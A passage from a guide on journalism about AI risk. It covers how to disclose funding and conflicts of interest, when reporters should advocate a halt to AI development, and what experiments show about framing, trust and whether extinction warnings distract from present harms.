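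When someone predicts an AI catastrophe, she wants reporters to ask who the person is, what ideas shaped the warning, and who pays for the person's work. She does not ask them to denounce the person. When the Future of Life Institute lobbies for regulation, for example, she thinks an article should mention that it received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. This is useful because a reader might otherwise picture a small charity.

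Her most detailed example is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in cinemas in March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people with very different views whether AI will be good or terrible for his child. His interviewees include Eliezer Yudkowsky, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, critics of present-day AI such as Emily Bender, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The film ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and a code viewers can scan to reach a website.

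Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects that the film places Harris between the pessimists and the optimists. His centre had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about extinction. She adds in a note that, by the producers' account, Harris approached them about AI after ChatGPT's release, and they chose their subject after watching his presentation *The AI Dilemma*. Harris's part in the film's origin is arguably more important than the funding, because a viewer who knows that an interviewee helped inspire a film will be less surprised when it adopts his conclusion.

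Harris openly told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would do for AI what Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* had done for climate change. The grant is weak evidence that money determined his opinions, since donors usually choose people who already agree with them. A documentary may argue for a cause, and this one gave the companies and their admirers a chance to speak. But a film that presents itself as one man's open-minded search should tell viewers who helped to start it and who benefits when they scan the code.

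Weiss-Blatt's own account has similar gaps. She accurately introduces Yudkowsky as the author of a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction but leaves out the quarter of a century he has spent writing about AI risk. By her three questions, readers should also know that she was preparing a book on the subject. Her claim that doom dominates the coverage depends on the period and the sample. She cites a study of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned helpful uses of AI. Nielsen acknowledges her work on sensational stories but finds that research mostly describes overall AI coverage as industry-led and generally positive. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a newspaper may print one alarming front page and 20 friendly reports about new products.

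Weiss-Blatt's evidence about donors can't show whether AI will cause extinction, and neither can anyone else's. But some of her best criticism concerns facts, which a reporter can check without knowing who funds her or the people she criticizes. In the film, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt responds by listing American laws that already apply to AI, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination. Leahy could reply that he was talking about development, while most of these laws govern how companies sell and use a system. However, the European Union's AI Act does regulate development, so his claim is at best true of some countries.

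### Do warnings of doom sell AI?

Some critics make the opposite charge, that the companies themselves promote fear. The Pulitzer Center, another organisation that pays for journalism about AI, accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" (*As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, 2026). It offers its fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate AI's present effects, so it too has a view about which harms deserve attention.

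The charge is plausible. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end civilisation is also calling it extremely powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Talk of a distant catastrophe can distract legislators from present harms such as discrimination. A company may also hope to shape strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Vicsek and colleagues use the term "doomsday hype" for writing that combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on disaster.

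But much of the evidence does not fit the view that extinction warnings are advertising for AI companies. If OpenAI saw them that way, it would be odd for the company to threaten groups that issue them and complain about a reporter linked to one such group. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which is hard to explain as marketing for Google. The warnings have also helped to produce the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes prison terms for developers, a risk that few advertising campaigns carry.

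Executives may believe what they say. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Weiss-Blatt quotes this as a boast, and Habryka has an obvious reason to exaggerate. But if he is even partly right, the same ideas reached both the campaigners and the executives, and nobody needs to have invented the fear to sell a product. The signers of the statement against Anthropic accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, which could be true whether or not its leaders' fear is sincere.

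A reporter who suspects that a company's warning about AI is marketing should look for evidence. Investor presentations that use the danger as a selling point would support the suspicion, as would warnings that reliably appear in the week of a product launch. The company's support for a law that would cost it money would weaken the suspicion. Showing that the company benefits from the warning is usually easy, but showing that it issued the warning in order to benefit requires documents or witnesses.

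### A disclosure checklist

The simplest rule is to tell readers about any interest they would be annoyed to discover later. These questions cover the common cases, and the suggested wording is only an example.

| Question | Wording if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does an outside donor pay for the reporter or the project? | "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute, which appears in this article, has also given it money." |
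| Does the publisher have a deal with, or a lawsuit against, a company in the story or a close rival? | "This newspaper licenses its articles to OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic." |
| Does someone quoted build, sell or own part of the product? | "Dr Lee, who helped design the hospital's agent and owns shares in the vendor, said ..." |
| Does someone quoted campaign for a remedy, or take money from a group that does? | "Harris, whose centre has received $500,000 from a group that campaigns on AI risk, said ..." |
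| Did someone quoted help to start the project? | "Harris approached the producers about AI before they chose the subject." |
| Does the piece send readers to an organisation? | "The code leads to a website run by the centre, which these donors support." |

Disclosing a conflict of interest is not always enough. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) has a rule, like Reuters', against reporters covering an AI company that employs their spouse. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promises to disclose the link whenever it reports on a funder or interviews its staff. It also states its opinion that AI may pose risks to society as a whole. It does not disclose friendships, a common exception but a significant one in a field where reporters, researchers and campaigners may know each other socially.

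Newsrooms that accept grants need a written agreement as well. AJI, the institute that publishes the American news site NOTUS, has a policy that follows a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News. The policy allows donations for coverage of a particular topic but gives donors no right to review or influence what reporters write.

The disclosure should be published with the story, close to the passage it concerns. NBC's late addition made an ordinary funding arrangement look like something the network had wanted to hide. Editors should also ask every side the same questions. If readers learn who funds a campaigner but not that a professor has shares in an AI company, they will distrust the wrong person.

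Disclosing an interest may not cancel the bias, even when an editor does it well. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advisers with a cash incentive differ from journalists, so the result is only a warning for editors.

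Readers can also make too much of a disclosure. The evidence on whether OpenAI sent legal threats to its critics is in the letters and court papers, which are the same whoever paid the reporter. Readers also can't learn from a disclosure which stories nobody had the money to investigate, or what a source the reporter never called would have said. If the hospital story quotes only the vendor, readers won't learn that the database manager had warned the executives, even if the newspaper fully discloses its advertising contract with the vendor.

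## Deciding whether the piece should take a side

A reporter who has contacted the vendor, the executives, the database manager and the campaigner, and has disclosed every interest, still has to decide whether to recommend anything. The article can quote the campaigner's call for a halt to AI development without endorsing it. Journalists who agree about the danger disagree about whether the reporter should also call for a halt. They differ partly over a writer's duties and partly over facts that researchers can test, such as whether readers trust an advocate less.

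### The argument for advocacy

The argument can be set out as four premises:

1. If companies continue to develop AI as they do now, the result could be a catastrophe.
2. The writer has studied the evidence and finds it strong enough to conclude that they should stop.
3. Readers of an article that describes the danger but no remedy will think that nobody needs to act, or that acting would be useless.
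4. A writer should not knowingly leave readers with a false belief about something so important.

The conclusion is that the writer should tell readers that AI development should stop.

How readers interpret silence depends on the kind of piece. Readers of a short news report about a flood do not infer that the reporter opposes flood defences, but someone who finishes a long book about AI and extinction without finding a recommendation may well wonder whether the author has one. A writer can also correct the false belief without endorsing anything, by reporting the remedies that others propose. The argument therefore justifies advocacy only if hiding the writer's own opinion would also mislead readers. This is plausible for a book that presents its author's judgment, but much less so for a news report.

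Extreme stakes also make a mistake in either direction worse. If a halt would delay treatments for diseases that kill millions of people, a mistaken call for one could do great harm. Showing that the danger is large is not enough to show that stopping is better than the alternatives.

### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) addresses people who work on AI risk, especially in policy. He thinks many of them fear that superintelligence will kill everyone but talk to officials about milder dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because they expect a better reception. He recalls a dinner where some of them were trying to persuade an elected official, and the boldest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within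 three years.

Soares argues that the milder message wastes the meeting, confuses listeners and sounds evasive. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened human extinction, and he thinks people found it suspicious that anyone who believed this would ask for reports. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the veto fits both theories.

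He finds better evidence in the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. They asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The endorsements show that some influential people will accept a blunt message, but not that bluntness works better, since nobody offered a similar group a milder book.

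In reply to the post, a commenter called Buck agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought it a mistake to treat a disputed belief as obvious, because listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to condescend or feign certainty. Another commenter, who puts the risk nearer 25% than 90%, thought that a campaign to stop AI could make things much worse in many possible futures. He compared it to Iranian leftists confidently calling for an end to the Shah's regime when they could not control what replaced it. He said he could not honestly say "stop" without saying what kind of stop he meant.

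Journalists can learn from Soares without becoming campaigners. If a columnist fears extinction but writes about deepfakes because her editor finds them more respectable, she is misleading readers about her reasons. If she writes about extinction instead, she can follow Soares's examples and state a blunt claim as her own opinion, as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", which leaves readers free to disagree.

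### Yudkowsky and the cost of a remedy

Unlike most calls for a shutdown, Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time* describes what enforcing one might require. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Critics accused him of advocating violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty. In notes added over the next two days, he replied that he meant lawful force by governments, with conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate. This fits the essay, which never proposes using nuclear weapons. But he also wrote in it that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, so readers had good reason to find it alarming.

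He also explained that he had been so explicit because laws and treaties rest on force, and he wanted opponents to be able to argue that his proposal was not worth the consequences. Few writers who call for a ban meet this standard. An editor can apply it by asking what governments would do to a company or country that refused. The answer will give critics their most damaging quotation, but readers can't judge the whole proposal without it.

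Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan. He wrote that he was describing what survival would require and that he expected everyone to die. A writer may recommend something unlikely to happen, but readers need to know that it is unlikely. His account of the companies' safety plans dates from the month GPT-4 was released and is now only of historical interest.

### A reporter who decided to argue

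Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist who has written about AI for *The New York Times*, *Nature*, Bloomberg and several left-wing magazines, according to his newsletter, *Obsolete*. He also makes a case for stopping AI development in his 2026 book of the same name, whose subtitle accuses the AI industry of racing to replace people and promises to explain how to stop it. The book's website points readers to a September 2026 opinion article in *The Guardian* whose headline ends "It's time to shut it down".

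In *Help me launch Obsolete* (2026), Lovely describes how he came to this position. When he listed the harms that could follow from machines able to replace all human labour, he found that only stopping would adequately avoid them. He knew the people he had to convince would reject this, so he looked for proposals that would not make him seem naive, such as "Build a pause button". He later decided that, in trying to impress serious people, "I wasn't actually being serious myself".

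Lovely is describing, from his own experience, something close to the milder message that Soares complains about. He adds that he first had to persuade himself that stopping was possible. Growing public concern about AI helped, and so did his research on the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s. He credits that movement with making Ronald Reagan reverse his position on arms control, but historians disagree about how much of the reversal was due to the movement and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, so the precedent is weaker than he suggests. A list of the harms that stopping would avoid also leaves out any harms it would cause.

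His openness lets readers check his reporting with his conclusion in mind. They can see from the book's subtitle that he wants to stop the race, the newsletter discloses a grant from an AI safety fund, and he asks people to criticise the book in public.

### The argument against advocacy

Reporters learn to obtain documents, compare accounts and persuade people to talk. These skills help them establish that a company shortened its safety tests, but don't help much with predicting whether China would keep to a treaty or deciding how to weigh a delayed medicine against a lower risk of extinction. When a reporter goes on from such findings to predictions and value judgments, readers may trust those more than the reporting justifies.

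A writer who calls for a halt may also lose readers and sources. People who oppose a halt may stop reading and miss the facts along with the opinion. A manager at Anthropic or OpenAI who could explain why the company released a model is unlikely to confide in someone who has publicly called for the company to be closed. The writer then hears mostly from the company's critics, and the next article is less accurate even if the writer tries to be fair.

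*The Case for Journalism on AI* (2025), which an employee of the Tarbell Center wrote in a personal capacity, says that good journalism "leads with questions rather than answers" and that people who mainly want to promote a particular solution may be better suited to other work. The post argues that journalists can change things without recommending anything. When Vox revealed the restrictive agreements that OpenAI had made departing employees sign, for instance, the company promptly changed them.

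Another of the post's examples supports the other side. The investor Ian Hogarth openly argued for a remedy in a *Financial Times* article headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", and the post credits the article with helping to create the political will for Britain's AI taskforce.

The post criticised outlets that dismiss talk of human-level AI as marketing. A reader objected in the comments that scepticism was a legitimate conclusion, and the author accepted much of this. Another commenter thought an article could be excellent whether it argued that AI would improve explosively by 2027 or that it was "just fancy autocomplete". This commenter faulted writers who gave no reasons and either rewrote press releases or expressed distaste for Silicon Valley. On this view, an editor should care more about whether an article supports its conclusion than about whether it reaches one.

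### What each side replies

Advocates respond to the point about expertise that newspapers have always printed policy recommendations from people with no special training. A reporter who has covered AI for five years may know more about it than the newspaper's editorial writer. Opponents can accept this and still want the reporter to move to the opinion pages, where readers expect a recommendation and another writer can answer it.

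The advocates' strongest reply is that leaving out remedies is itself a political choice, because an article that reports a danger and proposes nothing helps whoever benefits from the present course, just as American reporters in 1991 helped the supporters of war by not mentioning negotiation. Opponents answer that reporters can describe proposed remedies without endorsing any, for example by covering the Sanders–Casar bill and its critics. Choosing which remedies to report is political too, as advocates may point out, but a reader can compare the reporter's selection with the list of bills before Congress and see what is missing. It is harder to tell whether a reporter who wants a halt also looked for evidence against one.

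Neither side has good evidence about how taking a side affects a writer's access to sources. An employee who wants to expose a company may prefer a reporter who shares that aim. Lovely says he drew on hundreds of conversations, including with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but many of them probably happened before he publicly argued for stopping AI development. A better test would be whether people like Legg speak to him for his next book.

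### Does advocacy cost trust?

Researchers have tested the claim about readers, mostly using statements by scientists. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist. The statements ranged from a research finding to support for a particular policy. People found him about equally credible for five of the six statements, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

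This is evidence that not every recommendation destroys trust, but the result for nuclear power suggests that the effect depends on the policy. A call to stop AI could resemble either case. Each participant saw only one statement, so the experiment does not show what happens to trust in someone who campaigns for years. Readers may also hold a reporter to a stricter standard than a scientist.

A second experiment found that taking a side can greatly reduce trust among people who disagree. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told a random half of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told about it trusted *Nature* much less, were less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines, and trusted scientists in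 general less. Biden's supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

A newspaper that called for an AI slowdown would probably lose less trust than *Nature* did by endorsing a candidate, because endorsing a policy is less partisan and majorities of both American parties think AI is developing too fast. The two cases would be more alike if one party adopted the slowdown as its cause.

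An outlet's reputation affects how persuasive its advocacy is. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight, 2011) found that newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections influenced voters, but that an endorsement of a Democrat influenced fewer of them when it came from a left-leaning newspaper than when it came from a neutral or right-leaning one. By the same logic, a call to halt AI would be more persuasive in a business newspaper that usually supports technology companies than in a magazine that often criticizes them.

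Staying neutral does not guarantee trust either. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other. Declining to take a side can also anger readers who expect one. More than 200,000 people cancelled subscriptions to *The Washington Post* in October 2024 after its owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris. Many objected to an owner interfering days before an election, so the episode is weak evidence about newspapers that have never made endorsements.

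In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2021, 74% of respondents across many countries said they preferred news outlets to reflect a range of views and let people decide. On climate change, about four in ten respondents in the 2022 report wanted a range of views, and about a third wanted outlets to take a clear position in favour of climate action. Younger people and those on the political left were more likely to want outlets to take a position.

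The two surveys offered different answer options, so the gap between their results may exaggerate how much people's wishes change with the subject. The gap still suggests that many people who generally like impartial news would accept a news outlet taking a position on a danger they regard as established. "Climate action" is also a broad aim that includes measures as different as insulation and carbon taxes. The nearest equivalent for AI is "governments should do more to make AI safe", and a newspaper that called for a halt to AI development would be taking a much stronger position than the one those respondents wanted on climate.

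### Left, right and the meaning of "AI risk"

An advocate's readers may understand the danger differently depending on which outlets they already read. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected news articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to summarise each harm described in an article and sort it into one of seven categories. On a sample of 300 harms that people had also sorted, the model scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect.

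For the United States, they compared 7,893 articles from 69 outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles at left-rated and right-rated outlets that mentioned each kind of harm. One article could mention several kinds.

| Kind of harm | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
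| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two sides meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. The two sides also differed on what counted as "malicious use". Right-leaning outlets included the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets included AI that could "elevate extremist content".

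The outlets also differed in how they covered the safety of AI systems themselves. In Allaham and colleagues' examples, left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse, while right-leaning ones wrote about dangerous capabilities, loss of control and human extinction. Conservative readers may therefore already have read warnings about extinction.

The study has limits that matter here. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Only about 460 of the American articles came from outlets rated as on the political right. The statistical test treats every article as independent, so one website that published many articles could produce much of a difference. The researchers also counted kinds of harm but did not record whether an article recommended anything.

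Opinion writing since then has not split neatly between left and right. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* that September to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". The same month, the conservative Daily Wire published *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, which treated a former AI researcher's warning as a sales pitch for regulation. Yet Fox News had interviewed the same researcher, and the blurbs for Lovely's book include one from an editor at large of *Compact*, a magazine that publishes critics of liberalism from the left and the right. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, also finds that most disputes about AI do not follow the usual political lines.

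A writer who wants to persuade both groups should name the specific harm. "We must regulate AI to prevent misuse" could mean protecting conservatives from biased chatbots or protecting voters from far-right propaganda, and each reader will assume the meaning more familiar to them.

### Between neutrality and campaigning

The simplest compromise is to publish the piece as labelled opinion. On December 6, 2026, *Newsday* published *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) under its opinion heading. Dobie named four AI companies whose leaders had asked governments to limit them. He wrote that it takes "a certain moral depravity" to admit that one's actions can harm others and still refuse to stop, and he urged readers to heed the leaders' warning. All of this is legitimate in a column. But his statement that the industry has so far had "total freedom" is a factual claim that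 the European Union's AI Act refutes, and an opinion editor should have caught the error.

Opinion pages can also achieve balance across several articles, even if no single article attempts it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction and that people should challenge it. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), a column in *The Straits Times*, John Thornhill recommends stronger safeguards, partly because a disaster could provoke "regulatory overreaction". A reader of all three columns would meet a critic of the companies, a critic of the warnings, and someone who wants safeguards partly for the sake of progress.

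An editorial commits the whole publication, so it risks more than a column does. An editorial board that calls for a halt should expect readers to look for the same view in the news pages. It can help its reporters by publishing its reasons and the main objections, and by leaving the reporters out of the decision.

A piece can also report on solutions. The Solutions Journalism Network, an American organisation that trains reporters, asks that such stories cover a response to a problem, evidence of its results, lessons others could use, and its limitations. For the hospital story, a reporter could visit another hospital where a clerk approves each merge, count the errors before and after, and report how much the clerk's time costs. The method suits remedies that someone has already tried. Nobody has tried a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so a reporter can only examine how well parts of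 it have worked, such as export controls on chips.

Some publications exist to address a particular danger and say so. Former members of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, an annual judgment of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In 2020 about 40% of its coverage concerned nuclear weapons and 40% climate change, with AI part of a third area called disruptive technologies. John Mecklin, its editor in chief, discussed its AI coverage in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). When scientists and executives issued a statement about extinction from AI, the magazine's article on it also quoted a critic who called such warnings a distraction. A few weeks earlier, the magazine's chief executive had co-written an article for another publication comparing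 AI to the nuclear bomb. Mecklin saw no contradiction, because contributors had always disagreed.

The *Bulletin*'s mission determines which subjects get the most space, but contributors can reach different conclusions. Other mission-led outlets go further. Resilience, which belongs to the nonprofit Post Carbon Institute, published *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026) in October. Its summary states that humanity is handing over "executive control of nearly every key sector" to algorithms. An outlet's mission can explain why it printed that claim, but the claim needs as much evidence as it would in a newspaper.

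An open advocate can still report evidence that weakens their case. Jason Pramas, whose organisation is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, discloses the lawsuit in the second paragraph of *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026). He reports that Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 websites over a year, and quotes the Reuters Institute's warning that AI summaries may not be the main cause. He is less careful when he concludes that AI summaries stopped nearly half of the people who would have clicked through to a website. He bases this on people clicking through in 15% of searches without a summary and 8% of searches with one. But Google tends to show summaries for questions that a sentence can answer, and people might have clicked less after those searches anyway.

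### Petitions and marches

Newsrooms also restrict what their staff do outside their articles. The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* (2024), a handbook for its news and opinion departments, lets staff vote but forbids them to campaign or demonstrate for "efforts to enact legislation". According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Amid Protests and Elections, How Can Journalists Ethically Participate in Politics and Civic Life?* (2025), the ban covers marches and petitions on any issue of public concern. THE CITY, a nonprofit news site in New York, is more permissive and lets its journalists sit on local committees and join non-partisan demonstrations such as the Pride March, if this does not conflict with the subjects they cover.

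During the 2020 election campaign, NPR's *Guidance Reminder* told staff, "We don't sign political petitions," and applied the rule to employees outside the newsroom too. In 2021 NPR relaxed its policy to let journalists take part in some events supporting principles such as human dignity, if they first discussed it with their managers. Most mainstream outlets still bar political activity, according to the Online News Association's *Political activities by staff*. A paper on the subject from the Society of Professional Journalists says "almost no political activity is OK" for reporters who cover politics, and asks opinion writers at least to know all the relevant points of view.

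The *Times* rule would bar any reporter from signing the 2025 statement against superintelligence. THE CITY's rule might allow a restaurant critic to sign it, but not a reporter who covers AI. In October 2026 protesters stood outside OpenAI's headquarters with signs reading "Freeze AI Now". Reporters from either newsroom could have attended and taken notes, but one who covers AI could not have held a sign. Freelancers are harder to regulate, because an editor can set conditions for an assignment but cannot undo what the writer has already signed.

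Critics of these rules say that they hide reporters' opinions without removing them, and that readers would be better off knowing. But the rules also make it easier for reporters to change their minds, because a reporter who has publicly demanded a halt will find it embarrassing to report evidence that a halt would fail.

A petition also commits its signers to somebody else's words. Signers of the 2025 statement later disagreed about whether it called for a ban. A columnist who wants AI development to stop, by contrast, can define "stop", say who would enforce it and admit its downsides.

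## Checking what a story does to its readers

Writers on AI risk often assume that naming a company makes readers hold it to account, that calling AI inevitable makes them give up, and that talk of extinction either moves them to act or puts them off. Researchers can test these assumptions by giving similar groups of people different versions of a story and comparing their responses. Most experiments on whole stories have covered other subjects, such as poverty, road deaths and climate change. They show that a story can change whom readers blame, but usually has only a small effect on which policies they support.

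### Events and issues on television

The best-known theory comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), which distinguishes episodic news, which presents an issue through a particular event or person, from thematic news, which presents general evidence such as a trend. A report on the night the hospital's agent merged 3,000 files is episodic, while a count of similar errors at 40 hospitals would be thematic. American television news was mostly episodic. Between 1981 and 1986, for example, 74% of network stories about terrorism covered a specific act, group or victim.

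In Iyengar's study *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, residents of Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. The questions separated responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded that episodic news leads viewers to hold private individuals responsible for national problems, and so hides the part that political leaders play.

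The evidence for this is weaker than its reputation. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out that Iyengar used real newscasts, so his versions differed in much more than whether they featured an individual. His results also varied from one comparison to the next, and his evidence that blame affects opinions of policies and leaders was mainly correlational. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, write that his findings on poverty were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant. Iyengar's own summary in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs* (1987) calls the influence of framing significant.

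Later studies disagree about the direction of the effect. In Springer and Harwood's experiment with 197 students, an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the American state pension, won more support when it told the story of one self-reliant retiree than when it used statistics, as Iyengar's theory would predict. But Ostfeld and Mutz, who tested news about immigration on a national sample of white Americans, found mixed effects. When the story identified a victim who resembled the readers, they became more supportive of policies that would help, and when the victim did not resemble them, they became less supportive.

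Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, linked the answers of 3,270 Dutch people to news coverage of the economic crisis. Episodic news made people blame individual citizens less, the opposite of what Iyengar found. It also reduced blame of politicians, which fits Iyengar's theory, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

Campaigners nevertheless learn the theory as if it were a rule. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) tells them that the more episodic the coverage of an issue, the less likely citizens are to hold government accountable. A reporter who tells the hospital story through one patient with a missing allergy record can't rely on that effect or its opposite. A better reason to add the count from 40 hospitals is that it shows readers how common the errors are.

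### What context adds to a crash report

Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues (2019) avoided one of Iyengar's problems by writing three reports of the same invented crash. Each of 999 Americans read one. The first focused on the pedestrian, as most newspapers do. The second focused on the driver and replaced "accident" with "crash". The third added statistics and a description of the road. According to Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, readers of the second version blamed the pedestrian less. Readers of the third shifted blame towards the roadway and were more likely to support lower speed limits and safer street design.

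von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment with 1,537 Germans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and anything else, then gave their views on penalties and remedies.

| | Usual wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording and context |
|---|---|---|---|
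| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Other causes | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Support more police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Support redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Support a campaign telling pedestrians how to cross | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |

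Changing only the wording shifted less than five points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver. The third version, which added context, had a larger effect, but it also changed the facts. In the first two versions, the man was on the road "for as yet unknown reasons" and the driver had overlooked him. The third left out both statements and added that he was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, that the street had no pedestrian crossing, and that drivers there often broke the speed limit. All of these changes bear on who was at fault, so readers who changed their judgment may simply have been using better evidence.

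Context led readers to blame other causes more, but they also blamed the driver more, and the share who would send him to jail rose from 13.1% to 21.4%. Iyengar's theory suggests that context should instead shift readers' attention from the individual to the system. A writer who describes the pressures of competition in a story about an AI executive, to make readers less angry with the executive, could get the opposite result.

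The evidence on remedies is weaker than the study's abstract implies. The abstract reports that context increased support for structural interventions, but support for redesigning the street and choices between two street plans showed no statistically significant differences. Support for police checks did rise significantly. The groups also happened to differ somewhat in their politics. Of those who read the version with context, 19% would have voted for the far-right AfD, compared with 24% and 27% in the other two groups. That could account for part of a difference of a few points.

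### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, and her colleagues argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from what AI is doing now. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she gives biased algorithms, AI-generated images of child abuse and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries as examples of neglected harms. She blames both technology leaders and media outlets that want clicks. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a similar, earlier complaint from 2023, in which the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

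Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, the second's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

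The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

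In the second study, however, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study, and testing more hypotheses makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least immediately after people read headlines.

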